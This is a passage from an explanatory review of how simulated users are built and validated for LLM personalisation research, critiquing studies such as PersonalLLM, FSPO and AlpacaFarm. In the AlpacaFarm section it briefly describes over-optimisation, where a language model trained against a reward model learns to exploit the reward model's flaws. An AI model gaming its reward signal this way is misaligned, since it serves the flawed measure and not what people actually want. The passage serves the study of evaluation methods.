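These users are artificial in a way that even Grog isn't. A user who is 80% one reward model and 20% another has no age, job or opinions, so readers can't judge whether a pick suits the user, and nobody can recruit a similar person to check. Zollo and colleagues could only look for patterns in the picks. Their users tended to like educational answers and dislike very formal ones, but shared no preference for length or bullet points.

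They accept the objection as far as realism goes, and don't claim a "high-fidelity depiction of human behavior". They wanted a large population because some methods learn about a new user from similar earlier ones, and their own experiment used 10,000 earlier users. They consider profiles built on race or gender reductive, and point out that people's tastes are often hard to explain. They also wanted to avoid relying on GPT-4, which costs money and changes over time, or on human feedback, which is better but often impractical to collect throughout a project.

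PersonalLLM defends its simulated users mainly by analogy with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for years to test image recognition. Few people need a program that distinguishes 120 breeds of dog, yet progress on ImageNet led to progress on useful tasks. I think this is a reasonable defence for a benchmark, and giving the users no descriptions has an advantage, since a method can't guess their choices from a stereotype. But ImageNet contains real photographs labelled by people, while no person made any of the choices in PersonalLLM, so it is still an open question whether progress on it carries over to people. The simulated users are also perfectly consistent, while Dong and colleagues doubt that people's reliability would exceed 0.9.

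### Eight answers that rhyme with cat

Varied users are of little use if the candidate responses are all alike. One PersonalLLM prompt asks for five words that rhyme with "cat". All eight responses include "hat" and "mat", and seven include "bat". A user's favourite can depend only on small differences, such as whether the list is numbered or whether "chat" is better than "flat". The scores would still give each user a favourite, and the diversity measures would count different favourites among these near-copies as different tastes. This is probably an extreme case, since Zollo and colleagues found more disagreement on prompts with words like "imagine" and "poem" than on those that begin with "who" or "when".

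Candidates can be similar on open-ended requests too. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 such requests from real chatbot conversations. It measured similarity much as Thonet and colleagues did when removing duplicate situations, with 1 as the maximum. A single model's responses to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. Using eight models to write the candidates, as PersonalLLM does, may therefore add less variety than one would hope.

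In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that two responses to the same request typically have similarity scores of about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, while responses to unrelated requests score about 0.11. Pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8 between 20% and 32% of the time, compared with 61% of the pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Answering the same question therefore accounts for much of the similarity, but not all of it.

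When asked for a metaphor about time, language models mostly choose a river. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label the metaphors and found a river in 80.5% of responses from 15 recent models, and in 90.2% of responses that Jiang and colleagues had collected from 43 older ones. If a dataset maker drew four candidates at random, all four would include a river about 42% of the time using the recent models' responses and 66% of the time using the older models' responses.

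People also like rivers, and neither study has a usable human comparison. Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. One test asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, such as a fork. On a scale where 0 means identical, two people's answers differed by 0.738 on average, and two models' answers by 0.459. Individually, the models were about as original as the people. Telling the models to be highly creative raised their average difference to 0.576, still well below the human average. These tests are unlike most chatbot requests, but they suggest that models would offer a narrower range of options than a group of people would.

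Jiang and colleagues also had 25 people rate each response, and found that reward models' scores matched the average ratings less well where people disagreed. This directly affects PersonalLLM's simulated users. Some of the mismatch may be unavoidable, since the averages probably differ less in those cases. But a personalisation benchmark needs to represent disagreement, and reward models seem least reliable there.

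### What people choose when the options are wider

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, studied whether people want any of the missing options. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, each with four responses. One response was Llama 3.3 70B's default, and the researchers chose the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values.

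The study focused on two scales from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from valuing economic and physical security ("survival") to valuing self-expression. Participants' preferences covered every combination. When 21 models answered the same requests in English, nearly all their responses fell on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores fell within the models' range.

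That figure leaves out picks of the default response, which made up 35% of choices in India and 61% in the United States. Zhang and colleagues excluded these picks because the default usually duplicated one end of the scale. Excluding them makes sense for measuring values, but it means the other 59% don't necessarily dislike what models write. With the default picks included, people leaned towards self-expression, though a significant minority in each country leaned the other way.

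Dataset makers usually sample candidate responses independently, and these tend to repeat the model's default. Zhang and colleagues found a traditional response in only 15% of sets of four sampled this way, and a survival-minded one in 30%. They then asked a model to write four responses at once that "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. With this method, 60% of sets contained a traditional response and 53% contained a survival-minded one.

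GPT-4o's responses to the request "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" varied more when it wrote four together than when it wrote four independently. The independent responses all began "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Of the four written together, one welcomed the break, another offered to talk through the task, and a third suggested starting work for five minutes.

Zhang and colleagues also tested how much the candidate responses affect learning. GPT-4o acted as a user with one fixed preference, such as traditional values, and chose among candidate responses to PRISM's prompts. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on those choices, with DPO as the last step, and had GPT-4o compare its responses with the original model's. The table shows the percentage of comparisons the trained model won, where 50 means no improvement.

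| Preference | One model, independent candidates | 21 models, independent candidates | One model, candidates written together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 48.9 | 56.3 | 81.2 |
| Secular | 52.8 | 52.7 | 70.1 |
| Survival | 50.9 | 61.6 | 80.8 |
| Self-expression | 67.6 | 63.2 | 95.8 |

GPT-4o made the choices in every column, so the candidate responses must account for most of the difference. Even the original PRISM responses, which came from 21 models, helped much less than four varied responses from one model. Because GPT-4o was both the user and the judge, the experiment doesn't show that people with traditional values would like the trained model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the method on only two scales.

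They used it to build Community Alignment, a dataset in which people make the choices. It contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. The median participant made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM. Llama 3.3 70B wrote all the candidates, so their variety still depends on how that model portrays diverse values. GPT-4o also wrote DnD's three actions together, but none of them let Grog charge the tower.

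### Preferences that no pick can reveal

A better simulated user can't make up for missing options, because methods like FaRM learn only from the differences between candidates. Suppose one feature is "urges the user to get back to work", and all four replies to the procrastinator rate 1 on it. The feature then adds the same amount, its weight, to every score and cancels out. Weights of 10 and −10 predict the same picks, so we can't tell from the data whether the user wants a push or would hate one.

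If none of the options offered a push, a user who wanted one would have to choose for another reason, perhaps the friendliest wording, and the method would learn that they like friendly wording. Repeating the picks, adding more users, or replacing the simulated user with a real person wouldn't help.

Before collecting any picks, dataset makers could rate the candidates on the features they care about and count the sets in which the ratings differ, since only those sets can reveal a preference for a feature. If only 15% of sets contained a traditional response, about ten of DnD's 64 training situations could reveal a preference for one, compared with about 38 if 60% did.

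## Unstable choices and what dataset makers do about them

A simulated user with good options may still not choose consistently. When a language model plays the same person and compares the same two answers ten times, it may pick one answer six times and the other four. The order of the answers may affect the choice, as may the randomness in how language models generate text. Often, though, the profile has too little relevant information, such as when it gives a person's age, job and country but the question is about cake.

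Some dataset makers discard unstable picks, some average them, and some keep them because real people waver too. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) discarded some unstable picks and rewrote the users' profiles to prevent others. FSPO, or few-shot preference optimization, trains a language model to read a handful of a user's picks and answer that user's next question accordingly. The training needs many users with many picks each, so Singh and colleagues generated about 1.4 million examples in which a model made all the choices.

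### From three traits to 1,500 users

The examples come in three sets. In Reviews, users want positive or negative reviews, short or long, of films, shows and books. In ELIX, they want explanations that suit their education. Roleplay, whose users most resemble whole people, has about 420,000 examples and covers everyday questions such as which film to watch on family night.

For Roleplay, Singh and colleagues generated 1,500 profiles, 30 for each combination of age, location and gender. GPT-4o wrote some questions that anyone might ask and others tied to a trait, such as an older person's question about retirement.

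To get varied answers, the dataset makers first had a model list several viewpoints on a question, then write a separate answer from each. For "How can I learn to cook a delicious meal?", one viewpoint might favour a YouTube video, another a recipe book and another a cooking class. Without this step, ten answers to the same question from a small Llama model had an average similarity of 0.96, where 1 is the maximum. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's word choices more random, only lowered this to 0.94. Using viewpoints lowered it to 0.78, and combining viewpoints with several models lowered it to 0.71.

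GPT-4o then played each user and compared the answers two at a time. Singh and colleagues preferred comparisons because they found scores on a fixed scale noisy and inaccurate. They also measured how often users disagreed, and generated the data again if the disagreement was too high. Their method learns about new users from earlier ones, so it needs tastes that partly overlap. This makes sense for training, but it makes the amount of disagreement in the dataset partly a design decision. Regenerating the data may also have removed some users with opposite tastes, who would gain the most from personalisation.

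### Showing each pair twice

Singh and colleagues showed GPT-4o every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and dropped the pairs on which its pick changed. This works well against position bias, since a simulated user who always picks the first answer would have every pair dropped, but it is less effective against random picks, which match half the time. If a simulated user has a settled preference on 70 pairs out of 100 and picks at random on the other 30, about 15 of those 30 will remain, making up about 18% of the 85 labels left.

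Dropping pairs can also make a method look better than it is. Singh and colleagues applied the same filter when GPT-4o compared their trained model's answers with an untrained model's. Suppose the judge contradicts itself on 40 of 100 comparisons, and the trained model wins 48 of the other 60. Its win rate is 80% if the contradictions are dropped, but 68% if each counts as a tie, worth half a win.

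Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, kept the contradictory pairs. They also had GPT-4o choose in both orders, but recorded the average of the two picks, so a contradiction counts as 0.5. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a probability of 0.5 means that the two answers have equal scores. One of their datasets has 84 users with only two traits each, such as wanting long and formal answers. If two answers differ only in how funny and how polite they are, 0.5 is a fair record of what such a user prefers. But position bias can also override a mild preference, and that pair is then recorded as 0.5 too.

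*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) stores finer probabilities. The model gpt-6-luna played students with different profiles and chose four times for each prompt. All four choices were the same on 73% to 79% of prompts. Four identical choices count as a probability of only 0.9. This limit is sensible because four tries are too few to distinguish a student who would pick an answer 90% of the time from one who would pick it 99% of the time.

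### The vegan at the steakhouse

None of this helps when the profile lacks the relevant fact. Singh and colleagues describe a user whose profile doesn't mention diet and who prefers vegan cake recipes in one pair and steakhouses for date night in another. A real person could easily like both, but a method that tries to infer the user's diet from these choices will fail.

To solve this, they had GPT-4o go through a set of pairs for each user. If the profile gave enough information, GPT-4o labelled the pair. If not, it chose an answer at random and added something to the profile that would lead a later reader to the same choice. Finally, it labelled the user's pairs again using the longer profile. For instance, if the random choice was the vegan cake, GPT-4o might add a sentence about plant-based food to the profile, and it would probably not choose the steakhouse the next time.

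The printed profiles show the effects of this process. A 56-year-old Swiss financial analyst worries about the health effects of cooking methods and "appreciates character customization", a phrase that presumably comes from a question about video games. A 53-year-old travel blogger is interested in the van life movement and "concerned about fast food".

The repaired users are consistent because GPT-4o made them so. For example, it made one user vegan and then wrote the evidence, rather than discovering that the user was already vegan.

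Random choices may do no harm in training. The method has to learn that someone who picks the vegan cake will probably avoid the steakhouse, and it can learn this even if the user's preference was set at random. Singh and colleagues separately tested whether the trained model pleases real users, with 50 people. But the random choices can't show what people want, because a fair coin would make about half of the undecided users prefer the vegan option, whatever the share of vegans in the population.

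Singh and colleagues argue that the random choices protect against stereotypes. If GPT-4o filled every gap with whatever seemed likely, older users might always get the recipe book. With a coin toss, some of them get the YouTube video, and any combination of preferences is possible.

This is a good argument if the choices are random. But GPT-4o made them, and a language model told to choose at random may still lean towards the first option or the one it would recommend. Of the five profiles that Singh and colleagues print in full, three mention sustainability, three describe someone who likes films with a social message or a challenging perspective, and none describes someone who wants a mindless blockbuster. Five examples can't settle the matter, but they resemble the contented, community-minded people that Li, Chen and colleagues found in other model-written profiles. Using ordinary software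 to make the random choices would remove the doubt.

Another approach is to identify what is missing from a profile without inventing it. *Is He Extroverted?* (2026) starts from a basic profile of a person's age, gender and relationship to the speaker, and tests whether models can tell which other traits matter in a given situation. It points out that a simulation based on a partial profile can give the opposite answer to one based on a sufficient profile, even if the simulation is accurate. A dataset maker could use the missing traits to decide what to ask real people.

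*SimAI* (2026) treats variation as a merit. In one of its tests, several simulators repeatedly play a therapy patient from the same profile of two to five sentences. They score well if every version fits the profile and the versions differ from each other. This is reasonable, since many different patients could fit the same few sentences. By this standard, a simulated user who sometimes picks the vegan cake and sometimes the steakhouse may represent the range of people who fit the profile fairly well, even though it represents any one person poorly.

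### What the fall in entropy means

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of the repair by label entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a pick is. If a simulated user picks one of two answers with probability p, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms. Some values help in reading it:

| Split between the two answers | Entropy in nats |
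|---|---|
| 50/50 | 0.69 |
| 66/34 | 0.64 |
| 90/10 | 0.33 |
| 97/3 | 0.13 |
| 100/0 | 0 |

GPT-4o labelled a subset of the Roleplay pairs, with ten samples per prompt. The average entropy of its labels fell from 0.64 nats before the repair (roughly a 66/34 split) to 0.13 afterwards (roughly 97/3). But the average would also be 0.13 if GPT-4o split its answers evenly on 19% of the pairs and always gave the same answer on the rest.

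The original picks may have been even less stable than 66/34. Singh and colleagues' description suggests but doesn't confirm that they calculated the entropy of each set of ten picks and then averaged the results. If so, a fair coin would also score 0.64, because ten tosses often split six to four or seven to three, and those splits have lower entropy than an even one. GPT-4o would then have been picking almost at random until it made up information about these users.

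The final 0.13 is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-4o had written its own choices into the profiles. Singh and colleagues drew the test prompts at random from Roleplay, so the test probably included pairs that had shaped the profiles. A harder test would use only pairs that had played no part in writing them. If the user who picked the vegan cake also turned down a barbecue restaurant in that test, the repair would have produced something closer to a consistent character.

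The repair also changes the best score a learning method can get. If a simulated user splits its choices 66/34 on every pair, a method that always predicts the more likely answer scores 66%, compared with 97% if the split is 97/3. A researcher who compared scores before and after the repair could conclude that the method had improved when the test had only become easier.

### Adding noise on purpose

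The simulated annotators in *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) had the opposite problem of being too consistent. They judged general quality instead of playing particular users. GPT-4 with a single prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%). But a person's choice differed from the majority of three others about 35% of the time, while a GPT-4 choice differed from the majority of three repeated GPT-4 choices only about 10% of the time.

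They therefore created 13 simulated annotators by varying the model, the prompt format and the examples in the prompt. They also reversed a random 25% of the choices in the training data. By my simplest calculation, an annotator that agrees with people 65% of the time would then agree with them about 58% of the time (0.65 × 0.75 + 0.35 × 0.25).

Dubois and colleagues added the noise to reproduce an effect called over-optimisation. A reward model is an imperfect guide to what people like, and a language model that trains against it for too long learns to exploit its flaws. Models trained using people's choices improved for a while and then got worse. With choices from the single GPT-4 prompt, they kept improving, so a researcher would have concluded that training could safely go on much longer than it can. The decline reappeared with the noisier annotators.

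The noise made the simulation more realistic but the trained models worse. The table shows how often people preferred each model's responses to those of a reference model:

| Training | Human win rate |
|---|---|
| Before learning from any preferences | 44% |
| Noisy simulated annotators | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People's choices | 55% |

Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend the noisy annotators for developing methods and a single consistent one for training a model that people will use. They left the random flips out of their evaluations because uniform noise doesn't change which model ranks higher. The rankings from simulation and from people had a correlation of 0.98, or 0.94 for only the models they had trained themselves.

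Random flips are a crude imitation of people, though. They reverse obvious choices as often as close ones, while a real person seldom prefers an answer that ignores the question. They also can't represent differences in taste, because adding random mistakes to the choices of someone who likes long answers doesn't produce the choices of someone who likes short ones.

PersonaGym adds the noise to what users write instead of what they pick. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) used it to generate over 10,000 conversations with about 2,000 profiles in *Synthetic Interaction Data for Scalable Personalization in Large Language Models*. One model plays the user, another plays the assistant, and a "distractor" model spoils some of the user's messages by adding typos, removing a detail such as a budget or deadline, or making the user contradict themselves or change their mind halfway through a request.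 PersonaGym also hides part of each profile at random, so the simulated user acts on incomplete information from the start.

PersonaGym records a user as satisfied with a response if they make no follow-up request. Human raters agreed with these labels 89% of the time and rated the messages with deliberate flaws, such as typos, 4.94 out of 5 for plausibility. Raters can easily recognise a plausible typo, but their ratings can't show whether real users make typos or change their minds as often as the simulated ones do. Real users also commonly give up and close the window, and this rule would label them satisfied.

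### Letting the model decline to choose

A model could also report that it doesn't know. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave four models the profiles of real people and asked which of two responses each person would prefer. The models also stated their certainty from 1 to 100, and Dong and colleagues counted scores above a threshold of 80 as high. These are GPT-4's results on PRISM's conversations and OpinionQA's survey questions:

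| | PRISM | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with high certainty | 90.8% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy with low certainty | 70.3% | 60.2% |
| Share of cases with high certainty | 12% | 16% |

GPT-4's certainty was informative but rarely high. GPT-3.5's was much less useful, and on OpinionQA the model did no better when it was certain. Offering a tie option instead didn't help, because the models hardly ever chose it.

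Dong and colleagues blame thin profiles for much of the difficulty. They note that knowing someone is a doctor is little help in predicting which drinks that person likes. People had the same trouble. On 300 OpinionQA cases, the majority vote of three strangers who read the profile was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3%.

Dong and colleagues tested whether certainty depended on the profile by removing everything from it except the person's religion. On OpinionQA, the number of high-certainty cases fell from 480 to 10, as it should if certainty depends on the profile. On PRISM it fell only from 120 to 92, and GPT-4 was still right on 88% of them. Dong and colleagues explain that one of the two PRISM responses was often clearly better for any reader. A dataset maker who kept only the high-certainty picks would therefore get accurate labels, but many would come from pairs where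 the user's identity hardly matters.

Models also tend to answer when they shouldn't. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes an experiment in which models silently assumed values for missing facts 41.1% of the time. It also cites *AbstentionBench* (2025) as finding that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average. A simulator that silently assumes missing facts will fill in a user's diet without recording it in the profile, which is worse than FSPO's repair, where a reader can see the addition.

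Stated confidence needs checking too. In *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026), one uncalibrated method for combining judges kept 87% of cases at a confidence of at least 0.9, but was right on only 77.7% of them. *SCOPE* (2026) tests the judge on pairs for which the human choice is known, then sets the cut-off for accepting a pick so that the error rate among those accepted stays below a chosen limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) does the same for judgements of whether an answer is correct.

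These guarantees hold only if the new cases resemble the ones with human labels. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) had a panel of model judges predict the results of A/B tests, in which companies show two versions of something to real customers, and accepted a prediction only when the majority was above a threshold. This picked out cases that the panel could predict, but a preplanned test on new data showed that such a gain can easily disappear. The problem is worse for invented users, because there are no human choices from which to set the threshold.

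### How wrong picks affect a score

Random label errors limit the score any method can reach. Suppose a dataset offers three candidates, as DnD does, and 20% of the labels are wrong, with the errors split evenly between the other two candidates. A method that always finds the true pick would score 80%, because it would match only the correct labels.

If 80% of the labels are correct, a method that finds the true pick 80% of the time scores only 66%. It gets 64% from matching correct labels (0.8 × 0.8) and 2% from matching wrong labels by chance (half of 0.2 × 0.2).

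If a fifth of GPT-4o's picks were random errors of this kind, a method's score would be 10% plus 0.7 times its true accuracy. FaRM scored 69.4% on DnD, so it would have found the intended pick about 85% of the time. No method can consistently score above the ceiling these errors set, so under the same assumptions FaRM's score also means that no more than about 31% of the picks can be random errors.

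Systematic errors impose no such ceiling, as the simulated user who always picked the longer candidate showed. Suppose one gives every older person the recipe book, although 20% of them would rather have the YouTube video and nobody wants the cooking class. The labels are wrong just as often as before, but the results look very different:

| | 20% random errors | 20% systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
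| Two picks for the same case agree | 66% | 100% |
| Score of a method that predicts people perfectly | 80% | 80% |
| Best possible score | 80% | 100% |

The 100% goes to a method that has learned the rule "older people get the recipe book".

Repeated sampling reduces only the random errors. Taking the most common of three picks, and breaking ties at random, would cut them from 20% to about 9%. The systematic errors would stay at 20%. They would also pass the other checks, because the simulated user would choose the recipe book whichever order the answers came in, and would do so with low entropy and quite possibly high certainty. Someone would discover the mistake only by asking the older people and finding that a fifth of them wanted the video.

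## A model trained on simulated choices and tested on real users

GPT-4o made the picks for the 1,500 users in FSPO's Roleplay dataset, and nobody asked real people to check them. But Singh and colleagues asked 50 people whether a model trained on those picks gave them better answers, and about 70% of the time it did. This is the best case for using simulated choices as training material, because it suggests that a model can learn something useful to real people from them.

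### Learning to read a handful of picks

FSPO trains a single model once. To adapt to a new user, the model only reads that user's picks, and its weights don't change.

Singh and colleagues trained the model on one simulated user after another. For each user, the model saw eight of the user's picks followed by a further question, and learned from the user's pick between two answers to that question. If the question is how to learn to cook, training might make an answer recommending a cooking class more likely, and one recommending a YouTube video less likely, after picks that favour sociable activities. It might do the opposite after another user's picks. Because one answer can't satisfy both users, the model has to learn how earlier picks relate to later ones. Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn.

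The training has two stages. The model first learns to imitate the chosen answers, and then learns from both answers using IPO, a relative of DPO. Let h be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the chosen answer, minus the same amount for the rejected one. The penalty is

(h − 1/(2β))²

where β is a constant set in advance. DPO always rewards a larger gap between the two answers, while IPO aims for a gap of fixed size.

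In a variant, the model first writes a description of the user from the picks and then answers with that description in its context. In the paper's example, the model inferred from the 53-year-old travel blogger's picks that she loves nature and cares about environmental sustainability. It missed the travel blog, and her profile doesn't mention the environment. When she asked about volunteering, it suggested community gardens and nature reserves.

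### Simulated users as practice worlds

Singh and colleagues borrow an idea from robotics called domain randomisation. A robot that trains in one simulated room may learn habits that work only there. Engineers therefore randomly vary features of the simulation, such as the lighting or the floor's friction, so that the real room is likely to fall within the range the robot has trained on. FSPO treats each simulated user like one of these simulated rooms, and a real person like a room the model hasn't seen. Variety alone isn't enough, so the dataset makers also wanted consistent users with partly overlapping tastes.

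The analogy with physical simulation is weakest on its most important point, whether the simulated range covers the real one. An engineer can measure the friction of real floors and choose a range that covers them. Nobody has measured whether real people's tastes fall within the range of the 1,500 users GPT-4o simulated, so only a trial with people can test this.

### Fifty people and eleven questions

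The participants came from Prolific and were evenly split across genders and continents. Each chose between two answers to each of nine questions, and FSPO took these choices as input. They then saw 11 new questions, each with an answer from FSPO and one from a comparison model, in random order.

People preferred FSPO's answer to the untrained Llama 3.2 3B's 68.2% of the time, and to a supervised model's 72.3% of the time. The supervised model had learned to imitate the dataset's varied answers. Singh and colleagues kept the answers to about the same length, removed differences in formatting and matched the number of viewpoints in each pair. These controls make the result more convincing, because people often prefer an answer just because it is longer or better laid out.

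The paper also reports a p-value of about six in a billion, from a test that treats every answer as independent. But one person's 11 answers aren't independent, because someone who likes FSPO's general style may choose it every time. In the worst case, each person's answers carry only as much information as a single answer, and the 95% interval around the 68.2% would be roughly 55% to 81% with 50 people. If only half of the participants saw each comparison model, which the description leaves unclear, the interval would be about 50% to 86%. The improvement is probably real, but its size is much less certain than the p-value suggests.

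The small number of questions is another limit. If everyone preferred FSPO's answer on four questions and split evenly on the other seven, the win rate would also be 68.2%.

### Why real users were harder to please

FSPO did considerably better with simulated users, as these win rates against the untrained model show:

| Method | Simulated users | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model that reads the user's picks | 63.2% | Not tested |
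| IPO on everyone's picks pooled, with no information about the user | 72.4% | Not tested |
| FSPO | 82.6% | 68.2% |
| FSPO with an inferred description | 90.3% | Not reported separately |
| Untrained model that reads the true profile | 90.9% | Not applicable |

Some of the 14-point gap must come from people being less consistent, because every human choice counted, while GPT-4o's counted only if it chose the same answer whichever order the two answers appeared in. But inconsistency alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If FSPO's answers suited people as often as they suited simulated users, people would have had to choose at random on about 44% of the questions to bring 82.6% down to 68.2%.

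The simulated test was also easier than the test on real users. GPT-4o made the training choices and then played the users who judged the results, so FSPO could score better by learning which responses GPT-4o tends to choose. GPT-4o had also rewritten the profiles to make the choices consistent, so eight choices probably reveal more about a simulated user than nine do about a real one.

### The missing control

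The human trial shows that people liked FSPO's answers, but not that they liked them because the answers suited them personally. FSPO also learned what GPT-4o's simulated users tend to like in general, from hundreds of thousands of their choices. The untrained comparison model did not learn from those choices, and the supervised one only learned to imitate answers from the dataset.

The pooled model's result in the table suggests how much this could matter. Without any information about the user, it still won 72.4% of the time with simulated users, more often than the untrained model did when given the user's picks. FSPO scored 72.1% with four picks and beat the pooled model only with eight. Singh and colleagues didn't include the pooled model in the human trial. In a similar comparison with 530 people, Kirk and colleagues found that tuning to the individual added little to tuning on everyone's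 choices.

The most direct control would be to show each participant two FSPO answers, one tailored to their own picks and the other to a different participant's. The two answers would then be about equal in general quality, so any preference for the one tailored to the participant would come from personal fit. This would have taken little extra work, because the study's app had already prepared answers for every possible combination of picks.

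Shenfeld and colleagues ran a similar trial. They learned a set of scoring features from simulated users' choices, then asked 28 volunteers to choose between pairs of answers 15 times each. Their system selected the pairs during the session to be as informative as possible about how much weight the volunteer gave each feature. Volunteers preferred the tailored answers to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time, with a 95% interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. This result too could reflect either personal fit or scoring features that favor better answers for anyone.

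FSPO's test on PRISM measures personal fit more directly. FSPO predicted which response a new user had preferred 82.8% of the time, compared with 61.7% for a pooled model. But Singh and colleagues appear to have trained it on PRISM's own human choices for this test. If so, the result is evidence for the learning method, not for simulated data. They also don't say whether the example choices the model saw from each user came from the same conversations as the test pairs. PRISM's participants rated up to four responses to one message, so knowing that a user preferred A to B would help a model predict their choice between A and C.

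The questions in the Roleplay trial were meant to be everyday ones, such as requests for a good podcast or something to do at the weekend, and deliberately unlike those in PRISM. Singh and colleagues worried that adapting to people's values could reinforce their biases, whereas recommending the wrong podcast does little harm. The trial therefore can't show whether a model trained this way would serve someone who wants a traditional answer about family or religion.

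### An assistant that practised on 1,000 people

A proactive assistant speaks up without being asked, so it has to learn when people want to hear from it. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained one on simulated reactions. They took 1,000 profiles from NVIDIA's census-based collection and had GPT-4.1 write a week of activities for each. An assistant then proposed help at various moments, and the simulated person said whether it was welcome and what they would have preferred. One simulated person, a 52-year-old who works in human resources, wanted no reminders until he was out of the shower. These reactions produced about 100,000 examples for training a small Llama model.

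In the first human test, 34 participants each saw ten everyday scenes with two possible replies, and chose the personalised reply 62% of the time. However, the personalised replies were tailored to simulated profiles that the participants never saw. Their choices can show that these replies seemed sensible in the situation, but not whether the assistant can adapt to a real person.

In the second test, the same people gave feedback over ten interactions. The assistant used one group's feedback, ignored another's, and used a third's every other time. It adapted by slightly adjusting the model's internal activity, without changing its weights. The first group gave higher average ratings than the second for trust, comfort, satisfaction and two other measures, and the third group was generally in between. This design isolates the effect of using feedback, which FSPO's trial didn't do. But each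 group had about 11 people, so Xuan and colleagues treat the results as descriptive. The higher ratings also may not show that the assistant learned individual preferences, since almost anyone might prefer an assistant that learned to interrupt less.

Two results from Xuan and colleagues' simulated tests are reasons for caution. The assistant's decisions to speak or stay silent matched what the user wanted 87.5% of the time when GPT-4.1 played the users, but 40.4% of the time when Llama 3.1 70B did. Increasing the number of training profiles from 100 to 1,000 also brought no improvement. The researchers suspect that the extra profiles mostly repeated preferences already in the training data. Five raters checked 600 of the examples and scored variety lowest of the six qualities they rated, at 3.21 out of 5.

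### When practice with simulated users didn't help

The clearest failure comes from an experiment that changed only the simulated user. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a small assistant through conversations with different simulators. One simulator was an ordinary language model told to play a user with a particular goal, and another was the same model further trained on messages real people sent to chatbots. Judge models scored the conversations, and the assistants learned to raise their scores.

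In the human test, 283 people worked on a piece of writing, such as a blog post, with two assistants side by side for at least five turns. The table compares their choices with the judges' scores, which run from 0 to 100:

| Assistant's training | Score with role-played users | Score with simulator trained on real messages | Human win rate against untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.5 | 60.9 | – |
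| Role-played users | 88.5 | 72.9 | 50.6% |
| Simulator trained on real messages | 88.7 | 82.5 | 58.1% |

Training with role-played users raised the score by 20 points with those users but made no detectable difference with real users. Someone who tested the assistant only on the simulator that trained it would have concluded that the training worked well. Even without human testing, the second column gives reason to doubt that conclusion, because the two trained assistants look equally good with role-played users but differ by almost ten points with the other simulator. FSPO could be checked in a similar way by having a model other than GPT-4o play the users.

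More elaborate role-playing helped somewhat. On a benchmark of real users' requests, again scored by models, the assistant trained with plain role-played users beat the untrained one 55.4% of the time. Using real opening messages raised this to 59.9%, and instructions such as "Be Impatient" raised it to 61.3%, still below the 68.4% for the assistant trained with the simulator that had been trained on real messages. Suh and colleagues didn't test the improved versions with people. Using a larger model to role-play the users made no clear difference, but a larger version of the simulator trained on real messages produced a better assistant.

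This doesn't contradict FSPO's result. Suh and colleagues blame the role-played users' messages, which were tidier and more cooperative than real ones, whereas FSPO's simulated users only choose between finished answers. But their experiment also compares training on purely simulated users with training on something closer to real ones, and FSPO has no such comparison. An equivalent test for FSPO would train one copy on simulated picks and another on the same number of human picks, then let people compare the two.

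### When the simulated user can look up the answer

Simulated users seem more dependable when they don't have to invent what they want. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained an assistant to ask questions before generating an image. They started with people's detailed descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. The simulated user could read the full description but revealed a detail only when the assistant asked about it. The assistant earned a reward for each hidden detail that appeared in its final description.

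With patient simulated users, the assistant recovered 27.7% of hidden details before training and 78.2% after. In a preregistered test, 76 people tried to reproduce photographs over a total of 456 rounds, writing their own requests and answering questions for as long as they liked. The trained assistant's questions increased the images' similarity to the photographs by an average of 0.016, compared with 0.0085 for the untrained assistant's. People also answered fewer questions from the trained assistant, 2.81 per round instead of 4.90. The analysis accounted for repeated rounds by the same person, which FSPO's significance test did not.

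The test compared the trained assistant only with the untrained one, and a closer match to a photograph doesn't necessarily mean a more satisfied user. But the photograph gives both simulated and real users something definite to describe, whereas GPT-4o had no such reference when it judged whether someone would prefer a vegan cake.

The simulation still got part of people's behaviour wrong. Its impatient users stopped after a random number of questions. Training with these users improved the assistant, but not clearly more than training with patient ones, even when the test users were also impatient. Real people stopped sooner with the better assistant. Pranav M R and colleagues suspect that the participants stopped once they felt they had said enough, which a random limit can't reproduce.

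## The same experiment run with 530 people and their simulated counterparts

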